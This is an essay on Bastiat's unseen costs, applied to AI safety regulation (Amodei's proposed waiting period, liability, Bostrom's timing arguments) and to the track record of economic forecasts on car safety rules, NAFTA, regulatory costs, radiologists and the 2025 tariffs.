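Critics of AI regulation apply Bastiat's argument when they say that people can see the harm from a chatbot's dangerous advice but not the loss of a medicine that an AI system would have helped discover if regulation hadn't delayed its developer. The Cato Institute made this case against state and local AI rules in 2025, and the economist James Broughel has made it against AI regulation more generally.

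The argument is strongest against rules on ordinary uses of AI. A small company that sells hiring software in twenty states may have to satisfy twenty sets of rules, and the legal work costs about the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. The European data law seems to have had a similar effect on apps. The argument is weaker against laws like California's, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

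It also omits averted harm, which is as hard to see here as with medicines. If a safety test stops a model that would have helped a terrorist make a virus, there is no outbreak, and nobody knows that the test prevented one.

Critics can reply that the threat of ruin already gives developers good reason to avoid disasters, but a company can lose only what it owns. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, and could remove the danger for $50 billion.

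| | Expected loss avoided | Cost of precaution | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Developer | $10 billion | $50 billion | −$40 billion |

The developer may still pay for precautions, out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but its profits give it too little reason to. Most of the danger is an externality, so market prices are a poor guide to how much caution is worth buying. Much of the benefit also goes to other people. A company that speeds up medical research won't collect everything its discoveries are worth to patients, so it has too little reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on the model, so we can't conclude from the danger to others alone that companies move too fast.

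Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would rather make companies pay for harm afterwards than require approval in advance. The European Union's strict liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026. Liability works well for driverless cars because a crash has identifiable victims and Waymo can afford to compensate them. It works less well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it doesn't work at all if nobody is left to sue.

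### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, set out a definite proposal at the end of November 2026. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for a law that would require:

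- companies to assess the risks of their models
- outside testing and audits
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- limits on how fast AI can improve itself
- control over the pace of the most advanced development

The fourth item would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a new frontier model to help build the next one. Engineers already use AI for much of this work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If each model speeds up work on its successor, people could have less and less time to check each model before the next arrives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that such a process could bring enormous benefits but might also make people more likely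 to lose control of AI.

Amodei opposes stopping development altogether. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies want rules that will protect them from competitors. Bastiat would have understood the suspicion, since he expected producers to ask for laws that made their own product scarce. Audits and evaluators could well protect large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The waiting period is a less convincing example, because it applies to frontier models and so would slow the leaders most, giving smaller rivals time to catch up. Even a rule that benefits Anthropic could benefit everybody else.

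Sacks has also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they are worried. Anthropic has partly done so, delaying training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks and promising not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The main reason to want a law is that a company that waits alone gives up part of its lead and may not reduce the danger, because a competitor can carry on.

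Other critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, while six waits under Amodei's proposal for Congress would total 12 to 18 months.

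The wait would delay progress by less than its length, however, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. In a 75-day wait, engineers using the old model would do as much as they could have done in 60 days with the new one, so the next model would arrive only 15 days late. Customers could use the new model throughout. The short delay makes the wait less burdensome than it sounds, but also supports Häggström's complaint that the wait does little to slow the race. The wait would still provide 75 days to examine the new model before it helps to design another.

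### When delay pays

A delay is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *D* > *B*

where Δ*p* is how much the delay reduces the chance of a disaster, *D* is what the disaster would cost, and *B* is the benefit people lose by waiting. If a delay cuts the chance from 5% to 4%, Δ*p* is one percentage point.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The assumptions in the first row are that the next model would bring benefits of $2 trillion a year, that a 75-day wait would delay all of them by the full 75 days, which is the worst case for waiting, and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. Waiting would then lose about $0.4 trillion in benefits. The last three rows are for a disaster that kills everyone, with each of eight billion lives valued at $10 million.

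| Assumption | Δ*p* (percentage points) | *D* ($ trillion) | Δ*p* × *D* ($ trillion) | *B* ($ trillion) | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Benefits five times as large | 1 | 100 | 1 | 2.1 | No |
| Wait reduces risk less | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| Disaster kills everyone | 0.1 | 80,000 | 80 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Wait does not reduce risk | 0 | 80,000 | 0 | 0.4 | No |
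| Wait helps a less careful rival | −0.1 | 80,000 | −80 | 0.4 | No |

For a disaster of limited size, all three inputs matter, and reasonable people could disagree about each. If the disaster might kill everyone, the benefits hardly matter. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, so the case for waiting depends on whether it reduces the risk at all.

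Δ*p* is therefore the deciding input and the one we know least about. Researchers could estimate Waymo's effect on crashes because human drivers have thousands of them every year. There is no such rate for AI killing everyone, because it has never happened. Anthropic used its six-week delay to move staff to safety work and, by Amodei's account, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So developers can do useful work during a delay, but we don't know how much this work reduced the chance of a disaster, because most of those issues might never have caused one.

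The formula is also easy to abuse, since people can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster, or almost any risk by imagining large enough benefits. It is most useful for identifying which number people disagree about. Sacks said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, so he presumably thinks the chance of disaster is low and delay can reduce it only slightly. Häggström thinks the chance is high but that 14 days would barely change it.

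### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached opposite conclusions about the same trade-off under different moral assumptions. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he considered a future in which humanity settles other galaxies and supports vast numbers of happy people. Every year of delay means that some of those people never live, so the opportunity cost of slow technological progress is enormous.

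Yet Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. By this reasoning, a 75-day wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk even slightly.

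This conclusion gives great weight to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people already alive should put more weight on speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. He takes up that view in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die anyway without it.

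In his simplest example, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well and cures ageing, they might live another 1,400 years, roughly what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, they all die at once. With *p* as the chance that it goes badly, building it gives people a longer expected life than never building it if

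(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. An argument for rushing based on this number depends on the strong assumptions that AI would cure ageing, that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first, and that they would accept a gamble in which they would probably die soon. It also leaves out everyone who would be born later.

Above all, it compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while the actual dispute is about building it somewhat later. Bostrom also examines this choice, and under many assumptions he favours moving quickly until developers have a nearly ready system, then pausing briefly before using it fully, because safety work may be most productive once researchers have a real system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

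A rough calculation shows how long a pause his second view could justify. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and that if superintelligence succeeds, everyone still alive gains the same very long life. During a one-year wait, 0.75% of people would die and lose an 80% chance of that life, so the wait would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points to be justified. A 75-day wait would have to reduce it by only 0.12 points, and a ten-year pause by about 6 points. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support Amodei's waiting period and still reject Häggström's call to stop, unless stopping made AI much safer.

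## Forecasting indirect effects: methods and track record

Anyone who argues for or against a waiting period for AI models has to forecast how developers would respond to it. Arguments about tariffs, drug rules and privacy laws depend on the same kind of forecast. Bastiat hoped that foresight would spare people some painful lessons from experience, but economists have rarely checked how accurate their forecasts were.

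### A procedure and a rule to try it on

These steps turn his reasoning into a procedure:

1. State the counterfactual.
2. Ask where the money and labour will come from.
3. List how people could respond. They may switch to something else, leave the market, enter it, retaliate or take more risk.
4. Estimate the size of each response.
5. Add up the effects without counting any of them twice.
6. Work out who gains, who loses and when.
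7. Write down a forecast that could prove wrong.

Suppose a city wants to require better brakes on hire scooters. People take two million rides a year on 2,000 scooters at $4 a ride, and there are 20 injuries per 100,000 rides, or 400 a year. The brakes cost $300 a year per scooter and prevent 30% of injuries if people ride as before. If each injury counts as a loss of $10,000, the rule seems to prevent 120 injuries a year, a benefit of $1.2 million, at a cost of $600,000.

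But the operators were already buying scooters with better brakes, and a quarter of the fleet would have had them next year without the rule. The rule therefore changes only 1,500 scooters, costs $450,000 and prevents 90 injuries. That money pays for parts and mechanics. If the mechanics would otherwise have repaired buses, the city gives up those repairs. If they would have been idle, the true cost is below $450,000. This example assumes they would have been busy.

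Operators raise the fare by 20 cents, and people take 100,000 fewer rides. They replace half of those rides with trips on their own scooters, which the rule does not cover, and the rest with walking or the bus, where the risk of injury is low enough to ignore. One small operator leaves, and its rivals take over its scooters and customers. No new operator enters the market, and nobody sues the city in response. Riders who trust their brakes go faster, so scooters with better brakes have 16 injuries per 100,000 rides instead of the expected 14.

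| Assumption added | Injuries prevented in a year |
|---|---|
| Brakes prevent 30% of injuries | 120 |
| A quarter of scooters would have had them anyway | 90 |
| People take 100,000 fewer rides | 104 |
| Half of those trips move to private scooters | 94 |
| Riders go faster | 66 |

The 66 injuries are worth $660,000. The brakes cost $450,000, which already includes the $380,000 that riders pay in higher fares, because operators use the fares to recover part of the cost. The rides that people give up are an additional loss. Someone who gives up a ride because it costs 20 cents more loses between nothing and 20 cents, and these losses total about $10,000. If operators earned $1 on each of those rides, they lose another $100,000. The full cost is then $560,000.

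| | Gain or loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| People spared an injury | +$660,000 |
| Riders | −$390,000 |
| Operators | −$170,000 |
| Total | +$100,000 |

The net gain is a sixth of the first estimate, and it shrinks over time. If operators would have replaced another quarter of the fleet each year without the rule, the rule would make no difference by the fourth year.

The result depends most on how people ride. If there are 18 injuries per 100,000 rides instead of 16, the rule prevents only 38 injuries and the city loses $180,000. Before the rule starts, the city should therefore choose a similar city for comparison and publish its forecast of, say, 50 to 80 fewer injuries. The rule has to prevent 56 injuries to be worth its cost, so hospital records could show that it was a mistake.

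### Safer cars and faster drivers

Economists call the faster riding in this example a behavioural offset. It reduces the benefit of a safety rule:

actual benefit = (1 − *s*) × benefit if nobody behaved differently

Here *s* is the share of the benefit that people cancel by taking more risk. For the scooters, *s* is one third, because the brakes would have prevented six injuries per 100,000 rides but faster riding adds back two.

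Sam Peltzman, who had studied the 1962 drug law, made this argument about cars. In the 1960s the American government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), Peltzman said he had asked his research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without these rules, and the assistant could find no benefit. To explain this, Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that the rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then took more risks. Fewer people died inside cars, but accidents and pedestrian deaths rose, so in effect he put *s* at about 1.

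Later studies of the same rules mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

The offset seems larger when drivers notice a device and can use it to go faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties. But racing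 drivers win by using added safety to drive faster, so they are a poor guide to how commuters behave. A forecaster should expect some offset from a safety rule but needs evidence about the particular device to estimate its size.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described a more general problem in 1976. People act on what they expect a government to do, so a relationship measured under one policy may change under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The standard example concerns inflation and unemployment:

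*u* = 5 − 0.5 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Here *u* is the unemployment rate, *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, all in per cent. Suppose people expect 2% inflation. If it turns out to be 4%, wages lag behind prices, firms hire more and unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. An analyst who has only seen such years will conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A government that trusts this analysis may hold inflation at 6%, hoping for 3% unemployment. Unemployment does fall to 3%, but only until people start to expect 6% inflation. It then returns to 5%, while inflation remains at 6%.

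Tabarrok relied on the same idea when he replied to Krugman that firms plan differently for a lasting regulation than for a single broken window. Estimates from a temporary tariff can likewise be wrong for a permanent one, because a steel company may build a mill if it thinks the tariff will last.

Lucas wanted economists to start from things a policy does not change, such as what people want and what firms know how to make, and work out how people would behave under the new policy. General equilibrium models of trade are an attempt to do roughly this, but their record shows that the approach is not enough for accurate forecasts.

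### Predicting the North American trade agreement

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began removing tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Economists had tried to predict its effects with general equilibrium models, but twelve years later they had "shown little inclination to go back and check", according to an *Economist* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006).

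Timothy Kehoe, who had built such models himself, was an exception. His *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003, published in a book in 2005) examined three of the most prominent models and found that they "drastically underestimated" how much trade would grow and often failed to identify which industries would gain most. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, he later compared the predictions of Horacio Sobarzo's model with the growth of Mexico's imports from its two partners between 1989 and 2009. The table shows six of the 21 industries, with growth measured relative to Mexico's national income.

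| Industry | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Non-electrical machinery | 20.7% | 115.8% |
| Iron and steel | 17.7% | 92.0% |
| Wood | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Metal products | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| Chemicals | −2.7% | 218.5% |
| Tobacco | −11.6% | 575.5% |

Much else happened in those twenty years, so the agreement does not account for all the growth. But the model also did badly at ranking the industries. Across all 21, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was −0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were no help.

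The models' main fault was that they scaled up existing trade. If Mexico imports $100 million of one product and $1 million of another, and a model predicts 20% growth for both, it adds $20 million to the first and only $200,000 to the second. But trade grew disproportionately in products that the countries had barely traded before, where the models had almost nothing to scale up. Imports of miscellaneous nickel articles, for example, rose by 1,807%. The earlier lack of such imports was an unseen cost of the old tariffs.

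Kehoe got a correlation of 0.47 by assuming only that industries with a larger share of little-traded products would grow faster. He found this rule after the event, which makes a good fit easier to get. But Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, also tested the rule on four later agreements, using trade data from around the time each agreement began. The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.49 with what happened, compared with zero for a standard model that many governments use.

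Other researchers disagree about how badly the standard model does. In *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas gave it data from before NAFTA and came much closer to the actual changes in trade. In *Trade and Jobs* (2016), Rosnick and Baker, who are critics of trade deals, concluded that an official American model had misidentified the winning and losing industries in the 2012 agreement with South Korea. Their method is weak, however, because it assumes that without the agreement, trade would have kept growing as it did between 2006–2008 and 2009–2011, a period that included a financial crisis. One of their four tests on imports also found that the model's predictions did help.

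A Spanish example shows why scoring forecasts needs a counterfactual too. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, reports that a model's predictions of how a 1986 tax reform would affect consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual price changes. When economists added that year's fall in oil prices and poor harvest to the model, the correlation rose to 0.94. The model may have been right about the effects of the reform all along, even though its first forecast looked useless when compared with actual prices.

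### What regulations cost

American agencies have to estimate the cost of a major regulation before they adopt it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared these estimates with later studies of the actual costs for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or workplace safety. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three. The paper's 1999 version, which covers 25 rules, counts an estimate as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error.

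| What the agency estimated | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Firms spent far less than forecast on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues sum up such cases as "Society pays less, and it gets less." Later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had also misjudged benefits, overestimating them by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules and underestimating them for six, according to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*.

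Other rules cost less than forecast because people adapted. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry cost estimates ran as high as $1,500 per ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Engineers had found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, rather than the 5% assumed earlier, and competition among railways had made that coal cheaper to deliver. In another case, officials expected a limit on a farm chemical to force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle, but only three cows had to be destroyed because farmers changed their methods.

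Adaptation is therefore an unseen effect too. At a hearing on a rule, factory owners can list the equipment they would have to buy, but nobody can describe a process that an engineer has not yet invented. The agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that worked through prices or tradable permits, which let each firm look for its own cheapest solution. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) similarly concludes from a federal reappraisal of a mercury rule that giving firms a choice of methods lowers costs and helps them cope with surprises.

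The estimates in this record cover what firms spend on compliance but leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation, the losses that Bastiat's followers stress. The record therefore does not show that regulation costs less than its critics think. Harrington and colleagues cite general equilibrium studies in which the full long-run cost exceeds compliance spending by 30% to 50%. If an agency forecasts $100 million in compliance spending and firms spend $80 million, the full cost at those rates is $104 million to $120 million, which is more than the forecast even though the agency overestimated compliance spending.

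### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Employment of radiologists rose instead. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

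A forecast about jobs needs more steps than a forecast about what a machine can do:

radiologists needed = scans × hours per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

If AI cuts the hours per scan by 30%, a 43% increase in scans would leave hospitals needing just as many radiologists. Faster and cheaper scans also encourage doctors to order more of them, just as cheaper cloth once increased demand for what cotton workers made. Radiologists also advise doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton didn't account for these factors in his prediction. It could still come true if AI takes over the rest of the work or demand for scans stops growing.

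### The tariffs of April 2025

Forecasts made after the "Liberation Day" tariffs are harder to score because the tariffs soon changed. On 3 April 2025 the director of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimated that they would cost each household $3,800, according to ABC News' *What tariffs mean for the future of the economy* (2025). JPMorgan Chase thought the tariffs on China made a recession likely. In May the administration cut its main tariff on China from 145% to 30%. PBS's *Economists say Trump's tariffs are unpredictable* reports that JPMorgan then dropped its recession forecast and the Budget Lab lowered its estimate to $2,800. The Budget Lab also expected the tariffs to lower growth in 2025 by 0.7 percentage points and raise unemployment by nearly 0.4 points.

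By February 2026 the feared damage had not appeared. Inflation was 2.4%, lower than in the last months of 2024, and the effect on employment was "even more muted", according to The Irish Times (2026). Imports in October were almost 5% higher than before the first new tariff, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve article *Why has the U.S. economy been resilient to the largest increase* (Horwich, 2026).

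Forecasters were wrong partly because they misjudged the politics. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *Tariffs and Inflation* (2026), say that prices rose less than many had forecast in April largely because the actual tariffs were much smaller than the announced ones. They also found that American importers paid most of the tariffs, so forecasters who expected this were right. In an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Jeffrey Frankel adds that companies had stockpiled goods before the tariffs began, which delayed price increases.

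The forecasters also missed the effect of the boom in AI investment. Horwich describes a model in which, without the boom, imports would have fallen by 10% and the economy would have shrunk by 0.7%. Much of the equipment for data centres faced little or no tariff, so companies could keep importing it. The economists built this model afterwards to explain what had happened, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

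The Yale forecasts estimated how much worse things would be with the tariffs than without them, so neither low inflation nor later bad news shows whether they were right. Inflation rose again in 2026. Krugman (2026), in *On Inflation, Trump Snatched Defeat from the Jaws of Victory*, blames the tariffs and then the Iran war, but their effects are hard to separate. Several other economic indicators also weakened that year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Economy* (2026). The study of shop prices by Amiti and colleagues is a better test because it compares goods more exposed to the tariffs with goods less exposed.

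Supporters of the tariffs made forecasts too. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, promised an extra $600 billion a year in revenue, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Trump's Liberation Day Comes at Great Cost to Taxpayers* (2025). The Tax Foundation reports that all customs duties, including those from older tariffs, brought in $264 billion in 2025, far less than Navarro promised, though most of the new tariffs were in force for only part of that year. Wolfers (2026), in *We Don’t Know That Tariffs Don’t Work*, gave the administration an F on revenue and on four of its other goals, including bringing factories home.

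According to Newsday, very few economists made a recession their main forecast, and almost none expected inflation much above 4%. People who now say that economists predicted a disaster are remembering the most dramatic forecasts.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

In several of these cases, forecasters underestimated how well people would adapt. Traders found new products, power station operators found cheaper coal, and importers filled their warehouses. The growth of Chinese imports is an important exception, because economists expected displaced workers to find new jobs or move, and many did neither. Forecasters may tend to underestimate how well firms adapt and overestimate how well displaced workers do. A handful of cases cannot establish this, especially since researchers tend to check the forecasts that interest them.

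Errors also depend on who makes the forecast. Harrington and colleagues point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of their own projects, though they overestimate the cost of regulations. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, deliberately gave low figures to get projects started, then asked for more money once they were under way. A study of new railways in eight American cities found that local officials had overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. An agency and its contractors want a project to go ahead, whereas firms facing a regulation have an incentive to say it will be expensive.

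### Merton on surprises

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. He distinguished unanticipated consequences from bad ones, since a surprise can be welcome, and then gave several reasons why surprises happen.

One source of unforeseen effects is ignorance. Merton noted that it can be sensible to act without knowing more, because finding out takes time and energy that people could use for something else. Another source is error, especially the habit of assuming that what happened before will happen again. The NAFTA models had this flaw because they were based on the assumption that the products countries already traded would lead the growth in trade.

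People may also want an immediate result so badly that they do not consider the later effects, or may feel that their values require an action whatever its effects. A better forecast would not help in these cases, because nobody would consult it. For example, a steel company that lobbies for a tariff has little reason to pay for a study of how the tariff would affect tractor makers.

Merton's last reason is that a public prediction can change what people do. He thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to form unions, which helped to prevent that misery. The forecasts of April 2025 may also have helped to make themselves wrong. Coggan (2026) recalls in *The real Liberation Day* that share prices fell sharply after the announcement, and that a week later President Trump postponed many of the tariffs for 90 days. Fear of a recession may have contributed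 to that decision.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Claims about hidden effects are also a standard way of opposing change. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He found that opponents kept returning to three:

- Perversity: the reform will produce the opposite of what it intends, as when critics say that help for the poor makes more people poor.
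- Futility: the reform will change nothing important.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have, as when critics said that giving everyone the vote would destroy liberty.

Under the offset formula, futility and perversity are strong claims, because a safety rule is futile only if *s* equals 1 and perverse only if *s* is greater than 1. Most of the later evidence on the car safety rules puts *s* between 0 and 1, which means the rules work, but less well than their designers hoped. Hirschman observed that the two claims also contradict each other, because a reform cannot both change nothing and make things much worse.

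Hirschman meant to criticise conservatives but found that reformers used matching arguments. Reformers say that every reform will strengthen the others, which is the reverse of the jeopardy argument. They claim that history is on their side, so resistance is futile. When critics warn that a change will backfire, they answer that things are so desperate that people must act anyway. Some arguments about AI fit his list well. One side warns that safety rules will give the lead to a more dangerous country, and the other side warns that only immediate action can prevent a catastrophe.

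People have often claimed that reforms backfire, and some reforms do. The 2018 steel tariff, for example, probably eliminated more manufacturing jobs than it created. Hirschman's history of such claims doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence each time, and people can only supply evidence for a claim that is specific.

| Claim that nobody can check | Claim that could prove wrong |
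|---|---|
| Better brakes make riders reckless | Riders will go 10% faster, and the rule will prevent fewer than 56 injuries |
| Tariffs bring factories home | In three years, protected industries will employ 5% more people than similar unprotected ones |
| AI rules stifle innovation | Firms just above the rule's size limit will launch 20% fewer products than firms just below it |

Each claim on the right identifies who will respond, by how much and compared with whom. People making such claims should publish them before the results are in, because afterwards they can find an explanation for almost any outcome. They should also look as hard for hidden effects that hurt their case as for those that help it. For example, a critic who counts the products an AI rule prevents should also try to count the accidents it prevents.

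Peltzman's claim about cars was specific enough to test, even though it sounds like Hirschman's futility argument. Peltzman said which deaths would fall and which would rise, and he used a model that other economists could rerun with better data, as Garbacz did.
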